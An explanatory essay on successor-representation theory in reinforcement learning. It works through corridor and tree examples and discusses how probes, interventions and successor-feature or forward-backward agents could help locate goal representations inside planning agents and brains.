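# Could successor-representation theory help locate goal representations inside planning agents?

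## Planning agents, goals and the successor representation

A planning agent is an animal, robot or program that chooses actions based on where they lead. It may have one internal representation of its destination and another of the states it expects to pass through on the way. The successor representation (SR), an idea from machine learning that neuroscientists later took up, suggests where to look for each in a brain or an artificial neural network. An agent that uses the SR stores a map of the states it expects to visit separately from a record of what those states are worth. If learned agents work this way, the destination and the expected route should be represented in different places.

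Watching an agent is often not enough to identify its goal. A rat that turns left at every junction may be seeking the food at the end of the left arm, or it may be repeating a turn that was rewarded last week. This is a general problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) points out that different rewards can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so the evidence that separates them has to come from inside the agent.

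### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as one square of a grid. An *action* takes the agent from one state to another, either with certainty or with some probability. A *reward* is a number attached to a state, and a destination is a state with a high reward. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the probabilities of every move are fixed too. They can be written as a transition matrix T, where T(s, s′) is the probability that an agent in state s will be in state s′ one step later.

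The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later reward counted for less. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 counts for 8 if the agent is already there, 4 if it is one step away and 1 if it is three steps away. An agent with good value estimates can choose its next move simply by stepping to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

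The hard part is getting the values, and there are two classic ways to do it. *Model-free* learning stores them. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and corrects it after every step. Having moved from s to s′, it computes an error

δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

and shifts V(s) by a fraction of δ. The reasoning is that the value of a state ought to equal the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so any gap between the two is a mistake to reduce. This is temporal-difference learning. It is cheap, because at the moment of choice the agent only looks numbers up. But each stored number blends two facts, where the agent tends to go and what it finds there. If the food moves, the numbers along the whole path are wrong, and only more walking will put them right.

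In *model-based* planning, the agent learns separately which states follow which and how much reward each one gives. It works out values at the moment of choice by simulating what would happen, so if the food moves, the next simulation reflects it. This takes a lot of computation. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, as Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Predictive representations*, and an agent with little time cannot try them all.

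Psychologists have long used revaluation tests to find out what an animal has learned. The experimenter lets the animal learn a maze, then changes only the rewards or only the routes, and sees how fast its behaviour adapts. These tests matter for the SR because an agent that relies on it adapts quickly to changed rewards but slowly to changed routes.

### The successor representation

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed the successor representation (SR), which falls between model-free and model-based learning. It started from the idea that an agent should treat two states alike when similar states tend to follow them, so a state should be described by its likely successors. An SR agent stores long-run predictions, as a model-free learner does, but it predicts which states it will visit and works out their value later.

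The SR is a table, M, with one row and one column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to s′ if it starts in s and follows its policy, with each visit discounted according to how far off it lies:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

E is the expected value, the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The starting state counts as a visit at step 0.

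The transition matrix yields M directly. T holds the probabilities of being in each state after one step, T² (T multiplied by itself) holds them after two, and T³ after three. Discounting each of these and adding them up gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The last step is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, sets out the same derivation and shows that Google's original method for ranking web pages, in its personalised form, rests on the same matrix.

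Value now takes a single multiplication. If r is the list of rewards, one for each state, then

V = Mr, or written out, V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′).

Mr equals value exactly. The definition of value sums discounted reward over time steps, while Mr sums the same reward over states by multiplying the discounted number of visits to each state by the reward there.

The formula appeals to anyone looking for goals because it keeps information about rewards in r and information about routes in M. The separation is not quite clean, because M depends on the policy and the policy usually depends on the goal. Still, the formula is an unusually definite first guess about how an agent might be organised.

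### A corridor with four states

Take a corridor, A→B→C→D. The agent always moves right, and the run ends when it stops at D. With γ = 0.5, the SR is this table:

| Starting in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Row A describes the future of an agent standing in A. The agent is in A now, will be in B after one step, and will reach D after three steps, a visit that counts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The entries below the diagonal are zero because the agent never turns back.

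If the reward is 8 at D and 0 everywhere else, A is worth 0.125 × 8 = 1, B is worth 2, C is worth 4 and D is worth 8. Moving the reward to B changes r from (0, 0, 0, 8) to (0, 8, 0, 0), but M stays the same. A is now worth 0.5 × 8 = 4.

By comparison, a model-free learner in the same corridor has stored only the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. Even if it corrects the whole error at each step, which is as fast as temporal-difference learning can go, it needs four runs to reach the correct value for A after the reward moves to B. Its estimate for A is 1 after the first run, 5 after the second and third, and 4 after the fourth. The delay occurs because the old value of D keeps affecting the estimates for earlier states until repeated runs correct them.

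The example also shows a weakness of the SR. With the reward at B, the table gives C a value of 0, because an agent that always moves right never gets from C to B. That value is correct for this policy but a poor guide to action, since an agent that turned round in C would reach B one step later, which is worth 4. Carvalho and colleagues make the general point that when rewards change, the SR provides a good first guess at the new values, but exact values are available only once the policy has adapted.

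Two conventions can cause confusion, though neither affects the argument. If the agent stayed at D forever instead of ending its run there, visits to D would keep accumulating, and the last entry of row A would be 0.25 rather than 0.125. Some authors, including Carvalho and colleagues, leave the current state out of the count, which lowers every diagonal entry by 1.

### Learning the map from experience

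An agent rarely starts out with T, so it cannot simply invert a matrix. It can learn M by the same temporal-difference method that serves for values. After a step from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here η is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects at each update, and 1ₛ is a row of zeros except for a 1 in the position for s. The expression in brackets is an error like δ, but it has one component per state instead of being a single number. The rule moves the predictions from s towards the current predictions from s′, discounted by one step, plus 1ₛ, which counts the visit to s itself.

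In the corridor example, the table starts with all zeros and η = 1, so each update corrects the full error. After the first run, every state predicts only itself, and row A is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the second run, the agent moves from A to B, whose row now contains a 1, so row A becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The third run makes it (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the fourth completes it. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, found the same order in a simulated network of spiking neurons on a four-state track. The connections on the diagonal formed first and those between distant states formed last, because each connection builds on its neighbour.

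The rule doesn't include reward, so an agent can learn M while exploring without any reward and use it once a reward appears. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. Their agent first explored a maze at random. They then repeatedly placed it on one square that held a reward, without letting it walk there from anywhere else. When returned to the start, the SR agent took the shortest path to the reward on its first attempt. An agent with stored values and a single step of lookahead could not do this and would have had to find the way from scratch.

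Changing the routes gave the opposite result. Russek and colleagues trained the agent to reach a reward, blocked the usual path, and let it discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The SR agent corrected the row for that square and left the rest of the table unchanged. From the starting square, it headed straight for the barrier. The equivalent in the corridor would be a wall between B and C that the agent meets on a run starting at B. Its predictions for C and D in row B shrink towards 0, but the prediction in row A remains an eighth of a visit to D, so a reward of 8 there still gives A a value of 1. Russek and colleagues call such failures categorical because no setting of the learning rate or other parameters fixes them.

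They also describe a less rigid variant, which stores the one-step transitions T and computes M from them when it has to choose. This considerably changes the search inside a network, because the original kind of agent can hold M permanently in its connection weights, as a single layer that maps the current state to expected future states, whereas in the variant M would exist only as temporary activity while the agent is choosing.

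### From states to features

A table with an entry for every pair of states gets out of hand quickly. Ten thousand states need a hundred million entries, and a camera image has far more than ten thousand possible states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, that is, with a short list of numbers φ describing what is present. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ·w, where the *reward weights* w give the worth of each one. *Successor features*, written ψ, are then the expected discounted totals of each feature, and the value of taking action a in state s is

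Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

Suppose there is water at B in the corridor and food at D. An agent in A about to move right expects 0.5 discounted units of water and 0.125 of food, so ψ = (0.5, 0.125). If it is thirsty, with w = (8, 0), moving right is worth 4. If it is hungry, with w = (0, 8), moving right is worth 1. Barreto and colleagues also use thirst and hunger as an illustration. They treat tasks that share features as differing only in w, which they call "essentially the agent's goal". With one feature for each state, ψ reduces to the SR and w to the list of rewards.

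They also found a way around the problem with C. The agent keeps successor features for several policies. Given a new w, it computes each action's value under every policy and takes the action with the highest value. In the corridor, an agent that had stored both "always move left" and "always move right" would calculate that going left from C is worth 4 and going right is worth 0. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are accurate, the combined policy never does worse than the best stored policy.

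Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, built the split into a deep neural network that learned from raw pixels. One branch predicted future features, and a separate linear layer predicted reward. After the network had learned to reach the goal in a maze, they raised the reward there from 1.0 to 3.0. Updating only the reward weights, w, was enough to correct the value estimate at the far corner of the maze. This is a mild test because neither the goal's location nor the best route changed, but it shows that the reward weights can be updated without relearning the feature predictions, as the algebra requires.

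Recent work applies the idea in more demanding settings. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot controller on successor features in simulation, without giving it a particular task, and then ran it on a real Unitree G1. The operator specifies a task as a vector z. For a target pose, z is a learned encoding of that pose. For a reward function, z is an average of the encodings of many states, each multiplied by its reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to obtain z, by linear regression on a sample of rewards. Both methods let the system take up a new task without retraining. In these systems, z weights the successor features, as w does, but it is also an input to the policy and to the successor features themselves, so changing the goal also changes the predicted future.

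Engineers decided where to put the goal in such a machine, so finding it takes no theory. The interesting cases are animals, and networks that learned a task without being required to keep goals and predictions separate. They may have developed the same split, a different one, or none, with the goal absorbed into learned values or habits of action.

### Maps in the brain and tools for looking inside networks

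The theory is linked to the brain through the idea of a *cognitive map*. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term for an internal picture of the surroundings that an animal can use to find its way. His evidence was that rats learn the layout of a maze even when it contains no reward, which an animal that stored only values could not do.

*Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, and each one fires when the animal is at a particular location. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that these cells encode both the animal's current location and predictions of where it will be next. On this proposal, their joint activity is a row of the successor matrix M.

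*Grid cells* are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each is active at many regularly spaced locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Many researchers think these cells help with *path integration*, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Stachenfeld and colleagues noticed that the main mathematical components of M look rather like grid cells' firing patterns. Researchers still dispute whether the hippocampus holds an SR, as Millidge acknowledges.

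Artificial networks have the advantage that every unit can be inspected. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to record the activations for many inputs, label each input with the property of interest, train the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest. A high score means that the activations contain information about the property.

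A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates this problem with Othello-GPT, a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but it might in principle have reconstructed the board from information that played no part in choosing the moves. Researchers can test for this with an *intervention*, changing the activations during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Othello-GPT's did, which is good evidence that the probe had found the network's own record of the board.

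### What counts as a goal representation

Philosophers and language researchers have proposed criteria for when activity in a network counts as a representation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adopts three from the philosopher Harding: the activity carries information about some property, the system uses that information in its task, and the activity can misrepresent the property, causing corresponding errors in behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion on the ground that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing.

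A working definition for goals can stay close to the first two: a goal representation is something inside the agent that varies with the goal, that an observer can read out, and that redirects behaviour when someone changes it. A probe can show that activity varies with the goal and is readable, but only an intervention can show that changing it redirects behaviour. The intervention also needs a suitable task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) requires a task that can't be performed without grammatical number. For goals, the equivalent is a task in which the right action depends on where the agent is supposed to end up.

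The edit should redirect the agent to the new goal, not just disrupt its navigation. Damage to almost any part of a navigating network will make it miss its target, so a miss is little evidence of what that part was for. The edit should also work from different starting points, because a signal for only the next move, such as "turn right", would vary with the goal too, and changing it would alter what the agent did next. In the corridor, with an agent that can move both ways, an edit that installs B as the goal should send it right from A and left from C.

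The reward list r in an SR agent meets this definition, provided that the agent can update its policy or has several to choose from. To move the reward from D to B, an experimenter needs to change only the entries for those two squares, and the agent's values and choices change accordingly. A model-free agent has no equally compact representation of its goal. To give it the values that go with a reward at B, the experimenter would have to overwrite all four of its stored numbers, or nearly all thousand in a maze of a thousand squares.

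## What the theory predicts about where goals are held

For an animal, or a network that learned a task without a built-in SR, the SR is only a hypothesis about how the agent works, and it is useful only if it could turn out wrong. The equation V = Mr, which calculates the value of each state from a predictive map M and a vector of rewards r, leads to four testable predictions. An experimenter should be able to change the goal by changing r and leaving M as it is. The agent should need less relearning when rewards change than when routes do. M should keep traces of old goals, because it depends on the policy the agent learned while pursuing them. M should not record when the agent will reach each state, because it sums discounted visits over all future times.

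### New goals and new routes

If the goal is separate from the map, replacing the reward weights should redirect the agent without changing the map, just as moving the reward in the corridor left M unchanged. In a network, an experimenter should be able to overwrite a set of units and redirect the agent while the activity that encodes expected visits stays the same. The experimenter has to check that activity soon after the overwrite, because acting on the new goal changes the agent's policy, which gradually changes M. The theory therefore allows the map to drift over a thousand more runs, but a map that changes at the same moment as the goal is evidence against a clean separation.

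The reward weights, w, could be stored in a network's connections instead of its activity. Russek and colleagues suggest that the brain computes expected visits in the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus and stores the reward weights in the synapses that lead from there to the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. If a network were organised like this, a probe trained on its activations would find the map and the resulting values but not w. A network that receives a different goal on every run must hold the goal somewhere in its activity, because its connections stay the same from one run to the next. So it helps to know, before searching, whether the agent's goal ever changed faster than the agent could learn.

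An SR agent copes worse with a blocked path than with a moved reward because a wall changes every row of M from which the agent used to pass that point. These changes follow a simple pattern. In the corridor, a wall between B and C lowers the last two entries of row B by 0.5 and 0.25, and those of row A by half as much. Piray and Daw (2021) use this regularity in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*. The correction to M has no more independent rows than there are states whose exits have changed, and an agent can derive it from the old map with little computation.

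This weakens the test somewhat. An agent that responds at once to a distant wall may still have an SR and be patching it, or may be updating it between choices by replaying remembered steps, as another of Russek and colleagues' simulated agents does. But the agent can't have an SR that it updates only by walking.

### Traces of old goals

The successor representation, M, depends on the agent's policy, which the agent usually learned while pursuing a goal. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. For one square on the shortest route to the goal, the expected number of discounted visits is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy. Squares off the route get no visits under the best policy. Someone who could read the expected visits for every square under that policy would have a good idea of where the agent had been going, even after the reward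 had moved.

The trace can also lead the agent astray. Suppose it starts at S and can go to A or B. From A it can go on to a1 or a2, and from B to b1 or b2, where the run ends. Its old rewards taught it to go from A to a1 and from B to b1 with probability 0.9. The experimenter now puts a reward of 3 at a1 and 10 at b2, and lets the agent discover each by placing it there directly. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps from S counts for a quarter, so the old map gives these scores for the first move:

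A: 0.25 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.675

B: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.25

The agent goes to A, even though going to B and then b2 is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The agent has the right rewards and layout, but its map is still based on its old habit of turning towards b1. With this map, the agent would go to B only if the reward at b2 exceeded 27.

If the same agent starts at B, it should choose b2 immediately, because there it compares the two end states directly and its old habit no longer affects the comparison. The pattern to look for is a wrong choice at S and a right choice at B, since an agent that shows it has evidently learned about the reward at b2.

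Russek and colleagues simulated a maze version in which an agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points before a larger reward was introduced elsewhere. From the first starting point, even the variant that recomputes M from one-step transitions at the moment of choice headed for the smaller reward, because those transitions included its old habits. People have similar trouble when a new reward calls for a new policy, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

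One success on such a tree shows little, though. An agent that learned its map while choosing at random would expect each turn with probability 0.5. It would score A at 0.375 and B at 1.25, and correctly go to B. Piray and Daw point this out, and add that for any fixed policy it is easy to construct a choice that defeats it. With rewards of 6 at both a1 and a2 and 10 at b1, the random agent's map gives 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B, so it would wrongly choose A, although B is again worth 2.5 to an agent that turns the right way. A fair test therefore needs several arrangements of rewards.

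Piray and Daw also propose a map without this defect, which they call the default representation. Their agent has a default policy, such as moving at random, and pays a cost for departing from it. With that cost included, the best achievable values follow from a linear formula:

exp(v) = M P exp(r)

Here r lists the rewards at the possible end states, P gives the probability of stepping into each one, and M is a matrix related to the SR, computed under the default policy. The exponentials make the largest reward dominate the average. Without discounting, the value of A in the tree is log((e³ + 1)/2), about 2.4, and the value of B is log((e¹⁰ + 1)/2), about 9.3. These are close to the true best values of 3 and 10, and the agent goes to B. In a simulated ten-by-ten maze, the method found the shortest path between every pair of squares.

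It wrongly treats chance outcomes as choices, so when chance decides between a reward of 10 and a loss of 10, the agent plans as if it could choose the reward.

An agent that used the default representation would keep its goal separate from its map, as it would with the SR, but the map would hold no trace of earlier goals. Failing to find a trace therefore counts against an SR learned from the agent's own behaviour, but not against separate reward weights.

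### Expected visits without arrival times

M adds up visits over all future steps, so it loses their order. With γ = 0.5, an entry of 0.25 can come from a certain visit in two steps, an even chance of a visit in one step, or an arrival in three steps after which the agent never leaves. A probe trained on a single SR should be unable to tell these futures apart.

The experiment needs an environment where different futures can produce the same entry. In the plain corridor, an entry of 0.125 always corresponds to three steps, so a probe would recover the arrival time from the layout alone. Mazes with loops, waiting or chance events are better.

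The first-occupancy representation, which *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) discusses alongside the closely related SR, retains more information. It counts only the first visit to each state, and an agent can learn it with the same kind of temporal-difference update. Under this representation, the agent that arrives in three steps and stays has an entry of 0.125, while the other two futures still have 0.25. Without chance events, each entry is γ raised to the number of steps before the first visit, so the number of steps can be calculated from the entry.

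An agent could also keep several SRs with different discount factors. With γ = 0.9 the three futures give 0.81, 0.45 and 7.29, which are easy to distinguish. So good information about timing rules out a single SR, but not a set of SRs with different discount factors.

### Why a map may look like a grid

The algebra also suggests what the map might look like from inside. An eigenvector of T is a pattern of numbers over the states that T only rescales, so that Tv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Applying T twice rescales the pattern by λ², and so on. Therefore

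Mv = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)v = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)v = v/(1 − γλ).

Every eigenvector of T is an eigenvector of M too, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ).

On a ring of eight squares where the agent steps left or right at random, T replaces the number on each square with the average of its two neighbours. A cosine wave that fits round the ring m times keeps its shape and is multiplied by λ = cos(2πm/8). With γ = 0.5, the wave that goes round once has λ of about 0.71 and an eigenvalue in M of about 1.55, while the wave that alternates from one square to the next has λ = −1 and an eigenvalue of 0.67. Broad waves contribute most to M, so an agent with limited space would do best to keep those and drop the fine ones. Machine-learning researchers already use such patterns. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the leading singular vectors of a random policy's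 SR, a closely related decomposition, as ready-made features.

In an open room the waves run in two dimensions and partly resemble the firing patterns of grid cells. Real grid cells fire in a triangular lattice, in which each peak has six neighbours in a hexagon, but the derivation doesn't single out that pattern. Away from the walls, stripes with the same spacing share an eigenvalue whatever their direction, and any mixture of patterns with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. Three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another make the triangular lattice, while two sets at right angles make a square one.

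An extra constraint can favour hexagonal grids. Two crossing waves of height 1 add up to peaks of 2 and troughs of −2, but three waves arranged to form a hexagonal grid make peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, so the hexagonal pattern loses less if negative values are impossible. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* describes simulations in which a network compressed the activity of place cells by principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. Hexagonal grids appeared when the researchers allowed only non-negative connections, on the ground that most synapses from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* presents a model of spatial and relational memory that always develops periodic patterns, but some are square, even in hexagonal worlds. The paper cites a proof that the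 pattern depends on how the model penalises activity, and that hexagons result from either a ban on negative values or a penalty dominated by a third-order term.

Other ways of compressing a spatial map also produce hexagons, so hexagons are weaker evidence for an SR than they may seem. By the same reasoning, square grids are no evidence against one.

If the agent learned its map by wandering at random, T depends only on the layout of the room, so moving the reward doesn't change T's eigenvectors. Grid-like units, such as those that develop in some trained navigation networks, would then represent the map rather than the goal. Disrupting them should make the agent worse at reaching every goal but shouldn't redirect it to any particular other goal.

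A map learned on regular trips to one place should instead have eigenvectors that skew towards the agent's usual routes. Piray and Daw note that recorded grid cells respond to walls much more than to habits, which they take as support for a map based on a default policy.

### Other ways to hold a goal

There are at least three alternatives to the hypothesis that the goal is stored as separate reward weights. The goal could be a location marker, meaning activity at the goal's position in a spatial map. The network might instead have an explicit future code, with separate groups of units for where the agent will be after one step, two steps and so on. The goal might then appear only as the place where the path ends. Or training might have built the goal into a cached value or policy, so that no separate part of the network represents it. The table lists what each hypothesis predicts.

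| How the agent holds its goal | What a probe should find | What an intervention should do | Revaluation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward weights | The goal, in the same code wherever the agent stands, with expected visits elsewhere | New weights redirect the agent from every start and at first leave the map unchanged | Fast for rewards, slow for routes |
| Location marker | Activity at the goal's position in a spatial map | Moving the activity sends the agent to the new position | Fast for rewards, and for routes too if the network searches the map afresh |
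| Explicit future code | The agent's position at each coming step, in different units for each step | Changing one group alters where the agent is at that step | Fast for any change that enters the next recalculation of the path |
| Cached value or policy | Values or the next action, in a code for the goal that differs from place to place | No single compact change redirects the agent from every start | Slow for both |

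The rows overlap when the SR has one entry per state, because a reward list of (0, 0, 0, 8) is itself a location marker, with its only nonzero number at the goal's position. The two hypotheses make different predictions when the weights apply to features. If the agent in the corridor is hungry and its food is moved from D to B, a location marker has to move as well. A weight that makes food worth 8 stays the same, and the agent's record of where food is changes instead. If the agent becomes thirsty and the water is somewhere else, both the marker and the weights should change. An experimenter who only moves the target, without changing what the agent wants, won't be able to tell the two hypotheses apart.

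An explicit future code is an alternative to M more than to w, because it is another way of storing where the agent will go. A network could use this code for the steps and a separate location marker for the destination. Altering the units for step three might then make the agent detour to the chosen square before continuing to its original goal. This would show that the experimenter had found the plan but not the goal.

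Probe results are most likely to be misleading for cached policies. If a network learned to reach several goals, its activity will differ between goals even if it stores only action tendencies, and a probe trained and scored on the same positions can do well by picking up those differences. It is better to train the probe with the agent in one part of the maze and score it in another. If the network only ever had one goal, a probe has nothing to learn because the goal never varies, so the experimenter has to rely on interventions or further training.

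### Agents whose goals are in a known place

When a search for a goal fails, the agent may have no separate goal, or the search method may be poor. A researcher can help decide between these explanations by testing the method on an agent built on the theory. Such an agent serves as a positive control because its designers know that it has a separate goal and where that goal is.

Successor-feature agents are the simplest controls because their goal is the vector w. Recent designs offer harder cases. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes an agent with one set of successor features and two sets of weights, one for rewards and one for costs. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a cost of 1 for every step inside certain marked cells. It chose actions by subtracting the expected cost, multiplied by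 an adjustable penalty, from the expected reward. When the experimenters changed the costs, the agent adapted within a few interactions, without relearning the whole network. A search method that found only the reward weights would miss the agent's aim of avoiding the marked cells.

The successor matrix, which acts as the agent's map, can also serve as a control. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) built an agent that plans directly from a successor matrix and keeps its preferences about outcomes separately. Grouping similar rows of the matrix for a nine-by-nine grid recovered the grid's five rooms. A good method for locating goals in this agent should therefore find the destination in the preferences and the rooms in the matrix.

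The most general agents of this kind use forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021 in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. The agent explores without reward and learns two functions. F describes the future that follows from a state and an action, and B describes the ways of reaching a state. Their product, F·B, approximates the expected discounted visits to B's state after F's state and action, adjusted for how common B's state was in the training data. As with the humanoid robot, a task is a vector z, here a reward-weighted average of B over the training data. If the task is to reach a single state, z is B(goal). The agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

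If training is perfect, this choice is optimal. F predicts the future under the policy that z defines, so F·z is the value of each action under that policy. The policy also picks the action with the highest F·z, and in reinforcement learning, a policy that always picks the best action according to its own correct values is optimal. Touati and Ollivier can also make the agent avoid places by subtracting a multiple of those places' B vectors from the goal's B vector.

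These agents perform well enough to be worth searching for goal representations. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested them on 13 simulated control tasks, specifying each task's reward only after training. With good training data, forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on the reward. Successor features also did well when built on eigenfunctions closely related to the waves on the ring, but most other choices of features gave inconsistent results.

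In a control experiment, one researcher could train a forward-backward agent on many tasks and hand it over without saying which units hold z. A second researcher would run the search method, nominate a location and swap the activity there between runs with different goals. If the method works, the nominated units will be the ones that hold z, and the swap will send the agent to the other run's goal from any starting point. The second researcher should also receive an agent trained on a single reward with an ordinary value function, to check whether the method finds a separate goal representation where none exists. Success would not guarantee that the method works on other networks, because z enters a forward-backward agent as a single block of inputs, while a network that develops its own goal representation may spread it over many layers.

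Because F takes z as an input, a probe will find the goal in the predicted future as well as in z, and a new goal changes the map immediately. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) describes a one-step variant that would be a cleaner control. It learns the map for one fixed policy, so the map doesn't depend on the current task. Zheng et al. introduced it because F, B and the policy depend on one another in the original method, which can fail to converge. On small test problems the variant's errors were 100,000 times smaller, and over ten control domains it performed 24% better on average.

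Compression is the other complication. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and Ollivier expect a small number of dimensions to preserve broad, long-range patterns and blur local detail, for the same reason that broad waves dominate M. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (2026) notes that the leading methods still usually compress. If an agent ends up a few squares from its new target after a swap, the cause may therefore be a blurred z rather than a fault in the search method. Zheng and colleagues offer one check on the agent itself. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the best policy unchanged, so it should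 also leave F unchanged. If F changes, the agent hasn't learned an exact representation.

Reaching single places takes far less room than serving every possible reward. The appendix to *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* describes a ring on which the agent can step left, step right or stay put. With eight squares and three actions, an exact representation for all rewards would need 24 dimensions. Two are enough to reach any chosen square. The code for a square is a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to the square's number, and the score of a move is

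cos(2π(s + a − g)/8)

where s is the agent's square, g is the goal and a is −1, 0 or 1. An agent on square 1 with its goal on square 3 scores 0.71 for stepping right, 0 for staying and −0.71 for stepping left. If an experimenter replaces the goal's code with that of square 7, the scores for left and right change places and the agent turns round.

In this example, the goal's code is periodic, like the map's. Grid-like activity is therefore a sign of the map only if it follows the agent's own position. If a unit's activity varies periodically with the target's position while the agent stands still, that unit encodes the goal. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the agent's position and the goal independently.

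### What value learning can leave out

Many agents receive a goal as an input and learn how to encode it. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, January 2026) showed that what the encoding retains depends on what the agent learned it for. The paper compared value-based encoders, which learn to help predict the value of a state, with actor-based encoders, which learn to help choose actions.

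Their basic example can be set in the corridor. An agent that can move both ways starts in B. A goal at A and a goal at C are both one step away, so B has the same value for either. An encoder trained only to predict value needs only the distance to the goal, which is the same in both cases. But the correct action is left for A and right for C, so an agent given only the distance can do no better than guess.

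Hyeon and colleagues defined a code as sufficient for action if, given the state and the code, knowing the actual goal gives no further information about the best action. They proved that a code can allow perfect value prediction and still fail this condition. They also built a small grid world with two movable cubes, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. Across a large collection of codes, success depended much more on retaining information about actions than about values. Codes that kept only the goal's direction, and not its distance, tended to work.

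The difference persisted in simulated robot tasks with learned encoders. Each agent here has a planner that proposes subgoals and a controller that carries them out:

| Task | Success with a value-based encoder | Success with an actor-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes seen through pixels | 5% | 53% |

Poor value estimates don't seem to be the cause. Hyeon and colleagues found that the value function rose towards the goal along optimal paths, as it should, and that the controller using the value-based code still did poorly when given perfect subgoals. Keeping all the goal information wasn't enough either. On the three-cube task, agents that used the raw goal without an encoder succeeded 23% of the time, probably because irrelevant detail made subgoals harder to predict.

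Many agents have one branch that estimates value and another that chooses actions. A probe on the value branch may recover how far away the goal is but not which goal it is, even when the action branch holds that information. Failing to find a goal in the value branch is therefore weak evidence that the agent has none.

The encoders in these experiments also receive the current state, so they can describe the goal relative to the agent. A code for "one square to the right" means B when the agent is in A and D when it is in C. If an experimenter records this code in A and copies it into a run that starts in C, hoping to install B as the goal, the agent will go to D. The code still represents a goal, but the destination depends on where the agent starts. The theory predicts this shift as definitely as it predicts the destination for a fixed code.

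### Different splits with the same values

Even complete knowledge of an agent's values doesn't settle how it divides them into map and goal. Take any invertible matrix A. Then

ψ·w = (Aᵀψ)·(A⁻¹w)

because A and its inverse cancel. An agent with successor features Aᵀψ and reward weights A⁻¹w has exactly the same values as the original, and so makes the same choices.

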